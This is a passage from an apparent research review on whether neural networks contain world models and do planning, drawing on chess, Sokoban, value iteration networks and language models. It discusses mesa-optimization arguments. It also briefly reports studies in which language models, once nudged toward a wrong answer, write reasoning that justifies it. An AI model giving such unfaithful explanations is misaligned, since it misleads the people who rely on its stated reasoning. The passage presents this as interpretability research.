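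Uneven data can also distort the task vector after training, because the average gives most weight to the places that appear most often. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) introduced a correction called ZOL. It starts from the usual task vector and adjusts it by gradient ascent, using recorded data to estimate how much reward each candidate's policy would earn. ZOL searches over policies that the network has already learned, so it needs no retraining and simulates no routes. The table compares it with two earlier methods, ReLA and LoLA, which adjust the vector by trying out behaviour in the environment.

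| Method | Tries out behaviour first | ExORL, 16 tasks (average return) | OGBench, 8 tasks (average success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward alone | No | 592.5 | 0.45 |
| ReLA | Yes | 585.8 | 0.39 |
| LoLA | Yes | 616.9 | 0.42 |
| ZOL | No | 627.2 | 0.47 |

On ExORL, a set of simulated movement tasks such as walking and running, ZOL's average was about 6% higher than that of the forward-backward method alone. On OGBench, which has longer mazes and object-handling tasks, ZOL's advantage comes entirely from one puzzle, where the success rate rose from 0 to 0.14. Over the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.51 with ZOL and 0.52 without it. This kind of search can only find a better policy among those the network already has.

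Changing the task vector doesn't help when the environment changes, because the vector contains information about rewards, not about the layout of corridors, for example. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found that forward-backward agents could not produce reasonable policies when the transitions changed. They added a network that estimates which transitions currently apply, and this gave up to twice the return of the methods they compared it with.

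### Recovering a transition model from a policy

Although a goal-conditioned policy needs no explicit transition model, a sufficiently capable one must contain the same information. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this from four premises:

1. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same, and every state is reachable from every other.
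2. The agent observes the full state, and always gives the same action for the same history and goal.
3. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach the hall, then open the door", or a choice between such sequences. The number $n$ is the *goal depth*.
4. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

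It follows that anyone who can query the policy can estimate every transition probability $P$. For goal depths above 1, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. A questioner tells the agent to push the door 100 times and make it open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. A capable agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switches to "at most $k$" near $k = 70$. From these choices, the questioner can infer a probability of about 0.7 without looking inside the agent or watching it push the door.

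The limit on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $P$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for a goal depth of 11, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Its estimates for rare transitions may still be poor, because the error can be large compared with a very small probability.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth premise. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

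#### Agents with immediate goals

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy of this kind gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

Having an immediate goal is different from looking only one step ahead, since good stored values let a one-step agent pursue distant rewards.

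#### Random choices, partial views and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes most of the second premise by letting the agent choose at random and see only part of its environment. The agent's choices still reveal what it knows, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. If one option would succeed 90% of the time, the other 10%, and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must choose the better one at least 89% of the time. A questioner who knows how often the agent chooses each option can therefore tell which is better. The error again shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, though the estimate is less accurate than for an agent that doesn't randomise.

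Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals. An either-or goal about ten pushes of a door covers 1,024 possible sequences of results, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The new proof uses goals with only two sequences each, so their number grows only exponentially. The error also shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$.

### Whether the agent uses the model

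Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show what the agent uses the model for, and that planning is only one possibility. An agent would satisfy the premises without doing any planning if it only looked up the best action for each history and goal in a table that a planner had prepared in advance. A questioner could still recover the transition model from the agent's choices.

Such a table would be far too large to build for long goals. A network that handled long goals would have to compress the table, and representing the transitions might be an efficient way to do that. This is a plausible reason to expect a capable network to contain a usable model, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

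Forward-backward agents show how a model can be present but unused. If $F$ and $B$ are exact, their product gives the successor matrix, and rearranging the earlier formula $M = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$ gives the transitions:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,(I - M^{-1})$$

One could calculate $T$ from the trained networks, but the agent never does, because it only needs $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$ to choose an action.

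A detour test is one way to check whether an agent uses a model, but an agent that plans with a model might still fail if it can't update that model. Researchers can check more directly by altering a network's internal representation of a state and seeing whether its actions change to match.

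## Planners confined to one domain

A satellite navigation program can find a route between almost any two addresses on its map. If a road closes, someone can delete it from the map and the program will find a way round. But it can only find routes. If someone needed to get a parcel to another city cheaply by Friday, the program could plan the drive but couldn't suggest posting the parcel, because posting isn't one of the actions it can search over.

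A route-finding program is a *domain-specific planner*. It searches over plans, but its moves (driving along roads), its model (the map) and its type of goal (reaching an address) all belong to one kind of problem. General-purpose search would accept many types of goal. Some planners, such as Shakey's STRIPS, fall in between. STRIPS could work in a new setting once a programmer had written a new list of facts and actions.

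A domain-specific planner can also vary how far ahead it searches. A route planner that uses A* can keep extending routes until it reaches the destination or has no roads left to explore, so it might look six turns ahead for a nearby shop and two hundred for another city.

Researchers have to look inside a network for representations of future moves, an evaluator that scores the alternatives and a comparison between them, because retargetability alone is not evidence of search.

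### Building a planner into a network

Programmers can build all of these into a network's design. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, started from value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value using the values of the states that can follow it. On a grid, one round of this has the same form as two standard operations in image-processing networks. A *convolution* slides a small filter over the grid and computes a weighted sum of the numbers around each square. With one filter per action, this gives every square a value for each move. *Max-pooling* then keeps the highest:

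$$Q_a(s) = \sum_{\delta} \big[\, p_{a,\delta}\, r(s+\delta) + q_{a,\delta}\, v(s+\delta) \,\big], \qquad v(s) \leftarrow \max_a Q_a(s)$$

Here $\delta$ runs over the square $s$ and its neighbours, and $r$ is a reward map that the network computes from a picture of the grid. The filter weights $p$ and $q$ describe what action $a$ does. Training adjusts the filters and the reward map together.

Suppose the goal, with a reward of 1, is at the right-hand end of a row. The filters for "right" give a weight of 1 to the reward on the next square and 0.9 to its value. After one round, only the square next to the goal has a positive value, 1. The value of the square two steps away becomes positive in the second round (0.9), and that of the square three steps away in the third (0.81). After $K$ rounds, the network uses the values of the moves at the agent's square to choose one.

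A goal more than $K$ steps away therefore has no effect on the choice. Tamar and colleagues used more rounds for larger maps, for example 10 for an 8 × 8 grid and 20 for a 16 × 16 grid. These networks look ahead to a fixed depth, but one large enough to cover most routes on the map.

"Value Iteration Networks" compares the networks it is named after with two kinds of reactive network. All were trained to imitate the best routes on random maps, then tested on new maps. The table shows how often each reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

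| Map size | Value iteration network | Reactive network 1 | Reactive network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the second reactive network predicted individual moves slightly better than the value iteration network but completed far fewer routes. A single move into an obstacle ruins a whole route, and the value iteration network's errors tended to come at less important points.

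Using the same filters in every round also helped. When Tamar and colleagues gave each round its own filters, success on the 16 × 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, the same change lowered success from 98.2% to 91.9%.

The shared filters also limit what the model can represent. As *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out, a move must have the same effect everywhere on the grid, so a wall can't block it in one place. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes this as a problem because every action is allowed in every state. Tamar and colleagues' networks compensated by learning a large negative reward for obstacles, which discourages crossing them but doesn't prevent it. If the penalty were 5 for crossing a wall and 0.1 for an ordinary step, a planner without discounting would go through the wall to avoid a detour of more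 than 50 steps.

The network's goal can be anywhere on the map, but each new kind of problem needs a new network design. Tamar and colleagues adapted the network to search for pages on a website by giving it a graph of the site's main categories. Starting from random pages, it succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries, compared with 304 for a reactive network.

### Lookahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela runs its tree search outside its network, which has no planning module. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network looks ahead within a single pass, without the tree search. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

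The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those, and the ones that the main network got wrong. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The results therefore apply to difficult positions that the network handles well, many of which involve sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The evidence was weaker in the other 17%.

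The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. This let Jenner and colleagues look for future moves on particular squares. They report three lines of evidence:

1. **Replacing activations.** They made a small change to each position that altered the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a run on the original. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square they had changed, even the most influential other square gave a reduction of only 0.55.
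2. **Blocking connections.** Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Blocking what these heads carried away from the third move's destination, for the piece that would land there, had an effect of at least this size in 60% of the longer puzzles.
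3. **Reading out the move.** They trained a probe, a simple program that makes predictions from activations, to find the third move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

The first two experiments show that the network uses the information, whereas a probe shows only that it is present. Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents a move two turns ahead and that this representation affects its choice. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

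### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer lines. The fifth move's destination affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move's destination had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Seven moves therefore seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

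Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned common combinations as wholes, such as a sacrifice on one square followed by mate on another, without working out the moves step by step. But the head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves, and it responded to similar arrangements of squares at different points in a line. This counts against the idea that the network stored a separate pattern for each length of combination.

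To test whether the network represents alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and strongly predicted how each line would continue. About 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Replacing the activations on the first square of one line consistently made the network more likely to choose the other line, and replacing those for its third move often did too.

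Part of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1 and lowering one move's score therefore raises the probability of the others. If two moves each have a probability of 50% and the score of one falls by 1 on the log scale, the other rises to 73%. The result for third moves is more informative, because it suggests that the score for each first move depends partly on where that move leads.

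The lines of play seem to develop mostly separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation into thousands of small features. In each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two lists typically shared about 13 features, and only about three when the network strongly preferred one move. This separation doesn't rule out comparison, since one-step lookahead also scores its options separately before comparing them. But neither Cruz nor Lin and colleagues found a step that compares the predicted outcomes of different lines.

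### Correct moves lost in the last layers

Even when the network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move the network ranked first after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer, but a different move ranked first in the final output. Using nearly the same rules for selecting puzzles as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that the network solved.

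The forgotten puzzles still showed signs of lookahead. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could find it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The network's mistakes were mostly too cautious. The solution included a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the lookahead. They changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right before, so the change must do more than uncover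 solutions the network had already found. Puzzles reward bold moves more often than ordinary games do, so the preference for safe play may be useful in most positions.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. The network can therefore evaluate the resulting positions when given them as input, but its choice of move doesn't always follow those evaluations.

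Lin and colleagues describe a position in which the newer network missed a checkmate in one, which a planner that checked every legal move would never do. The network gave the mating move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. When the researchers removed one of the player's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 92%.

### A planning mechanism in Sokoban

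The clearest planning mechanism is in a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target. It learned from reward alone, without an explicit transition model. It has three convolutional layers, runs them three times before each action, and carries its activations over to the next action.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a network of this type represents the direction in which it will push a box from each square. In specially designed levels, they altered these representations in the last layer to favour a longer route. The agent then pushed the box along that route and solved the level 81% of the time, compared with 4% after random changes of similar size.

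Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. Some of its activations form grids, each representing movement in one direction. A high number on a square in a "box right" grid means that the network plans to push a box right from there. The plan develops in four ways:

1. Filters mark possible first steps next to the boxes and final steps next to the targets.
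2. Other filters extend these marks across the grid, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines but can also turn corners.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and weaken it until another path can replace it.
4. When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by altering the network. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. When they made the numbers at certain walls positive, the plan went through the wall. Erasing what the path grids had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the network's other grids. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other separately trained networks.

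This is close to what Tamar and colleagues built by hand, where the same filters are applied to every square and repeatedly pass information across the grid. The Sokoban network's designers also supplied the convolutions and the repetition, which probably made planning much easier to learn. But they didn't specify what the filters should do, and the network learned the two-way search and the pruning of blocked paths during training.

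An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that the network's plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent often walks in circles at the start of a level, which allows more rounds of computation before it commits to a push. The training levels were 10 × 10, but Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the filters that extend paths. A route planner that searches until it finds a path can handle larger maps in a similar way.

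#### How the network chooses between routes

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path grids to a value function, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the agent goes in the direction with the highest number. But the numbers don't measure a route's length, even though the agent was penalized 0.1 for every step in training. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects first. If a path grew one square at a time from each end, a six-square route would join up after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. By exploiting this timing, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two routes.

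They conclude that the network is what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. The network does choose between possible plans, but the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Its preference for short routes is only a side effect of how quickly paths grow, so whether it qualifies depends on whether the numbers in the path grids count as an objective.

### Which features remain undemonstrated

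The table shows what each study found.

| Study | Future moves | Comparison of alternatives | Evaluator | Changeable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues, value iteration networks | Values of future states, by design | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Any destination on the map |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Third move | Not tested | Not tested | No goal input |
| Cruz, chess | Fifth move, and weakly the seventh | Some evidence for two lines | Not tested | No goal input |
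| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Third move, even when the network fails | Not tested | Present, but the chosen move can contradict it | No goal input |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Whole routes | Yes, between competing routes | Partial, with no measure of length | New target positions, same type of goal |

The Sokoban network is a domain-specific planner, although it has only a rough evaluator. Bush and colleagues give examples of it forming plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appear or disappear. It can therefore plan for new arrangements of targets, but its goal is always to put boxes on them.

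The chess network is harder to classify. It is probably best described as a stored-response policy with some learned lookahead, because it represents future moves in difficult positions, but a general preference can override them. It also has only 15 layers in a single pass, so it can't keep computing until it finds a plan. The main step that hasn't been demonstrated is choosing a move by evaluating the positions at the ends of different lines.

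Neither the chess network nor the Sokoban network has been shown to use its planning machinery for a different type of goal. One test would be to train a chess network to win or lose depending on an input, then check whether it uses the same internal lookahead for both goals. A similar test could instruct a Sokoban network to keep boxes away from certain squares.

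## General-purpose search and the arguments that training favours it

The chess and Sokoban networks look ahead for only one type of goal. A process that accepts many types of goal can't rely on methods that suit just one of them. It also can't try every plan, because the number of plans grows too quickly. For example, a choice of three roads at each of 12 junctions gives 531,441 routes. General-purpose search is therefore practical only if some ways of saving work apply to almost any problem. The two main ones Wentworth describes are splitting a problem into smaller problems and solving an easier version first.

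### Saving work on any problem

Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can pick a city on the way, such as Sacramento, and plan the drives to and from it separately. Each part is another route-finding problem, so the same process can solve it with a different start and destination. Through this *recursion*, the process can keep splitting the parts until they are short enough to solve directly.

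If a halfway city divides the 12 junctions evenly, each half has 729 routes, and the planner compares 1,458 routes instead of 531,441. Even if it tries ten possible halfway cities, it compares only 14,580. It can also store the answers to subproblems that keep coming up, such as the quickest way from home to the motorway. A general-purpose search process may therefore contain many stored responses.

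The planner still needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which subproblems to work on first. *Constraint relaxation* is a general way to produce such heuristics. The planner ignores some of the problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the original problem.

Suppose the exit of a maze is three squares east and four squares north of the start. If there were no walls, the shortest path would be a straight line of length 5. A* can add this straight-line estimate to the distance covered so far. One passage from the start leads north and another leads west:

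- One square north, the exit is three squares east and three north, or 4.24 away. The total is 1 + 4.24 = 5.24.
- One square west, the exit is four squares east and four north, or 5.66 away. The total is 1 + 5.66 = 6.66.

A* explores the northern passage first. After three squares the total there is 6.16, which is still lower than the western passage's. If the northern passage then turns out to be a dead end, A* goes back to the western one.

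The estimate was misleading here, but it can't make A* return a longer route than necessary. Removing walls never makes the shortest route longer, so the estimate is never too high. Once A* has found a route of 13 squares and every unfinished route has a total of at least 13, none of the others can be shorter.

The planner could also relax the problem less, by ignoring the walls but keeping the rule against moving diagonally. The totals then become 7 for north and 9 for west, which separates the two passages more clearly. Leon Lang objected in the comments on Wentworth's essay that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because the planner must already have some idea of which constraints to drop. For example, it would get no useful estimate if it dropped the requirement to finish at the exit.

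#### Why heuristics carry over to new goals

Some heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with road trips between most pairs of places, but it is useless for moderating an online debate. The busy shopper's rule of finding a free hour first also suits a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema, but it is of little use to someone with plenty of free time.

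Wentworth explains this by pointing out that many of an environment's constraints apply to every goal. People can travel only so fast and have only so much money, whatever they are trying to do. If heuristics come from keeping a few of these constraints and ignoring the rest, many goals will share heuristics. Distant parts of the world also tend to affect each other through only a few quantities. For example, a shopper needs to know the price of oranges but not the weather in each orchard.

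Some goals are exceptions. The straight-line distance to the exit, for example, would not help someone who wanted to visit every dead end in the maze. But if most goals do share heuristics, a network that learns them for one goal has less to learn for the next.

### The argument from compactness

That general-purpose search can be efficient doesn't mean that training will produce it. Wentworth's argument that it will, which builds on "Risks from Learned Optimization", has four premises:

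1. Training presents a wide variety of problems, so a system has to be general to do well.
2. Training favours compact solutions, meaning those that need few parameters.
3. One reusable search process is more compact than a large collection of special methods.
4. The network's architecture is able to run such a process.

If all four are true, training should tend to produce general-purpose search, perhaps with a sudden gain in ability when it does.

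Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, use a toy model to show why variety matters. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, spread over $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a search process uses up $f(x)$ of those bits, but the process then supplies $x$ bits of its own in every situation. The total for each situation is

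$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

With invented numbers, let $P$ be 1,000, and let a search process that supplies 5 bits per situation take 600 to build. If there are 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without search and 45 with it. If there are 1,000 situations, each gets 1 bit without search and 5.4 with it. Search is worth building once there are more than 120 situations. Real situations share features, so a heuristic learned in one often helps in another, which would raise the break-even point.

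The second premise depends on how many settings of a network's weights produce the same solution. A solution that fixes only a few weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings produce it. In a network with ten weights that are each either on or off, a solution that fixes three weights is produced by 128 of the 1,024 possible settings, while one that fixes eight is produced by only 4. Training is therefore more likely to find the first solution.

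Mazes illustrate the third premise. A route with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits to write down turn by turn. A 300-character search program takes 2,400 bits and can also solve other mazes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a strong enough preference for short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if training contained only one maze. Recursion strengthens the case for a process that accepts different goals, because the same code can then handle the whole problem and its parts.

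### The cost of computation

Vendrov's objection starts from the fact that the short maze program does far more work when it runs than a program that reads out a stored route. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a result is the length of the shortest program that produces it, regardless of how long that program takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles it until it is in order. For ten cards, that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

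Programmers often prefer short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov imagines a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If a search takes 40 of those steps, only 10 remain for everything else, even if the search needs few parameters. Search is worthwhile only if it improves the answer more than heuristics using the same 40 steps would.

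This is mainly an objection to the second premise, since training a network of fixed size may not favour short programs. It also affects the fourth, because a network with few serial steps can't run a long search. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to discourage search and a penalty on description length to encourage it. They also thought that when training uses far more computation than the finished network, it is generally better for training to do most of the optimization and produce well-tuned heuristics.

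#### What Vendrov conceded

Wentworth replied with the arguments from relaxation and recursion. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov accepted that relaxation was a strong reason to expect training to produce something like A*, despite the computation it needs. Vendrov thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only for *recurrent* networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass. If one layer learns to split a problem, a later layer needs its own copy of that ability to split the pieces further.

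Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness. Weight decay, a standard training technique, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so it favours networks with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. Vendrov also argued that if most parameters in a large network were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2022, Vendrov put the practical limit at about a factor of two.

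Lucius Bushnaq answered that the freedom may not belong to individual parameters. For example, if only the product of two weights matters, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, but deleting either one ruins the result. Bushnaq also had early mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov agreed that this would be "definitely a crux for me".

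### Which kind of simplicity training favours

Later mathematical results suggest that the answer depends on whether the network contains a loop. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that run the same layers repeatedly and can keep extending their memory. Let $K$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the smallest nonzero size a weight can have. For very complex functions, the smallest weights that can compute the function satisfy

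$$\min \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \approx \frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

With $p = 2$, the left side is based on the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay keeps small. If the approximation already holds for a function whose shortest program has about a million bits, the function needs about 50,000 weights of the smallest size. Musat divides by the logarithm because a weight's position in the network also carries information.

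This supports the second premise for looped networks, but it doesn't resolve the objection about computation. Musat's networks can loop for as long as they need, so a slow search program is considered as simple as a fast one of the same length. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find.

It also does not support the argument that compact solutions cover more settings of the weights. Musat also considered increasingly large networks with weights drawn independently at random from a single distribution. Either almost none of these networks had small weights, or almost none ever produced any output.

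The result is different for networks without a loop. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates the size of a residual network's parameters to the number of logical operations in a circuit that approximates the same function. The match is loose, because keeping Jacot's measure small guarantees only a circuit with at most the square of the fewest possible operations. Jacot's measure also isn't the quantity that weight decay reduces.

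Search compares much less favourably when simplicity is measured by the number of operations instead of program length. A program that runs a 100-operation routine 1,000 times stores the routine once, but the corresponding circuit has 100,000 operations. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when a program's running time greatly exceeds its length, as it often does in search. This gives some theoretical support to Vendrov's doubt about compactness for networks without recurrence.

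#### Simplicity and the amount of data

Experiments add another complication, since the solution that training favours can change with the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The networks could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. The researchers predicted that a network would choose the solution with the lowest total cost:

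$$\text{cost of describing the solution} + N \times \text{cost of its errors per example}$$

Suppose a colour shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.5 bits per example, while recognising shapes takes 1,100 bits plus 0.1 per example. With more than 2,500 examples, recognising shapes takes fewer bits in total. In the experiments, the amounts of data at which networks switched features closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976.

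In the same way, a large and varied set of problems could make it worthwhile to learn a search process, but it could also favour a large collection of specialised methods. With enough data, Marty and colleagues' networks came to rely on the watermarks, even though this required memorising many arbitrary patterns. The study estimated a solution's complexity from how quickly a network learned it, and none of the solutions involved search.

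Different measures of simplicity can also disagree. Networks with random weights tend to compute functions that Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, can describe briefly. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) says there is little meaning in treating this as a proxy for a universal preference for short programs. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but Lempel–Ziv finds no repetition in them to exploit. A search program's moves could look equally irregular.

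Wentworth also appealed to compactness to explain why very large networks work on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that such explanations lack a proof connecting an individual model's simplicity to its performance on new data. Musat derives an upper limit on a network's error on new data from the size of its weights, but only for looped networks.

### Language models that reason in text

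Language models fit the first premise well, because their training covers a very wide range of problems. They also accept goals stated in words. In a single pass, the network produces probabilities for the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The program then adds one token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore use the text as memory and the repeated passes as a loop. Musat treats this as looping and cites proofs that it allows a transformer to perform any computation, given enough text. If each pass has 50 serial steps, as in Vendrov's example, writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 50,000 steps. This greatly weakens the objection that a transformer has too few serial steps for a long search.

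Suppose someone asks a model to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. The model might write that 8 × 4 is 32, then find that it needs to subtract 8 but can't make 8 from the remaining 7 and 8. It might next write that 6 × 4 is 24 and try to make 6 from 7, 8 and 8, which works because 7 − 8 ÷ 8 = 6. The text contains two approaches, a test of each, and a subproblem of the same kind as the original. The model could use the same method for a different target or to plan a dinner. This method is closer to general-purpose search than anything in the chess or Sokoban networks.

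Training on human writing may encourage general-purpose search. People often record their failed attempts as well as their solutions, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system that learns to predict how people optimize might reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. If so, a preference for compact solutions may not be the main reason that language models search.

Written reasoning can also be misleading. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which language models that were pushed towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations justifying it. Later work found the same in newer reasoning models. In these cases the model seems to have selected the answer before it wrote the reasoning, so the search that appears in the text did not produce it. Researchers can check for this by changing a step in the written reasoning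 and seeing whether the answer changes.

In the comments on *searching for searching for search*, one reader expected highly capable AI to come from search outside the network rather than from hidden search within a single pass. Someone replied that external search is easier to identify, but that its power is hard to judge without understanding the network's internals.

### Planning within a single pass

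Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of how far a model plans without writing the plan down. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways of writing the second line. A model can improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it can choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as the last word, which suggests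 that the model was writing towards a word it had already chosen. Having two candidate words is a step towards search, but the model need not have compared the lines leading to them.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same ability in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes, then added this difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. In one case, this changed Gemma 2's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They concluded that planning of this kind is universal and begins in models with only 1 billion parameters.

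Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a narrower conclusion by testing where the models keep information about the coming rhyme. In the larger models, probes could predict the rhyme from activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match. It did so up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, showed almost no response and kept using the activations at the last word of the first line.

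A model can rhyme without planning by looking back at the earlier word when it needs a rhyme. Altering the activations for that word would still change the rhyme, so the fact that Maar and colleagues could change it this way is weak evidence of planning by itself. In a better test, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to finish the second line. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line had already made that rhyme more likely.

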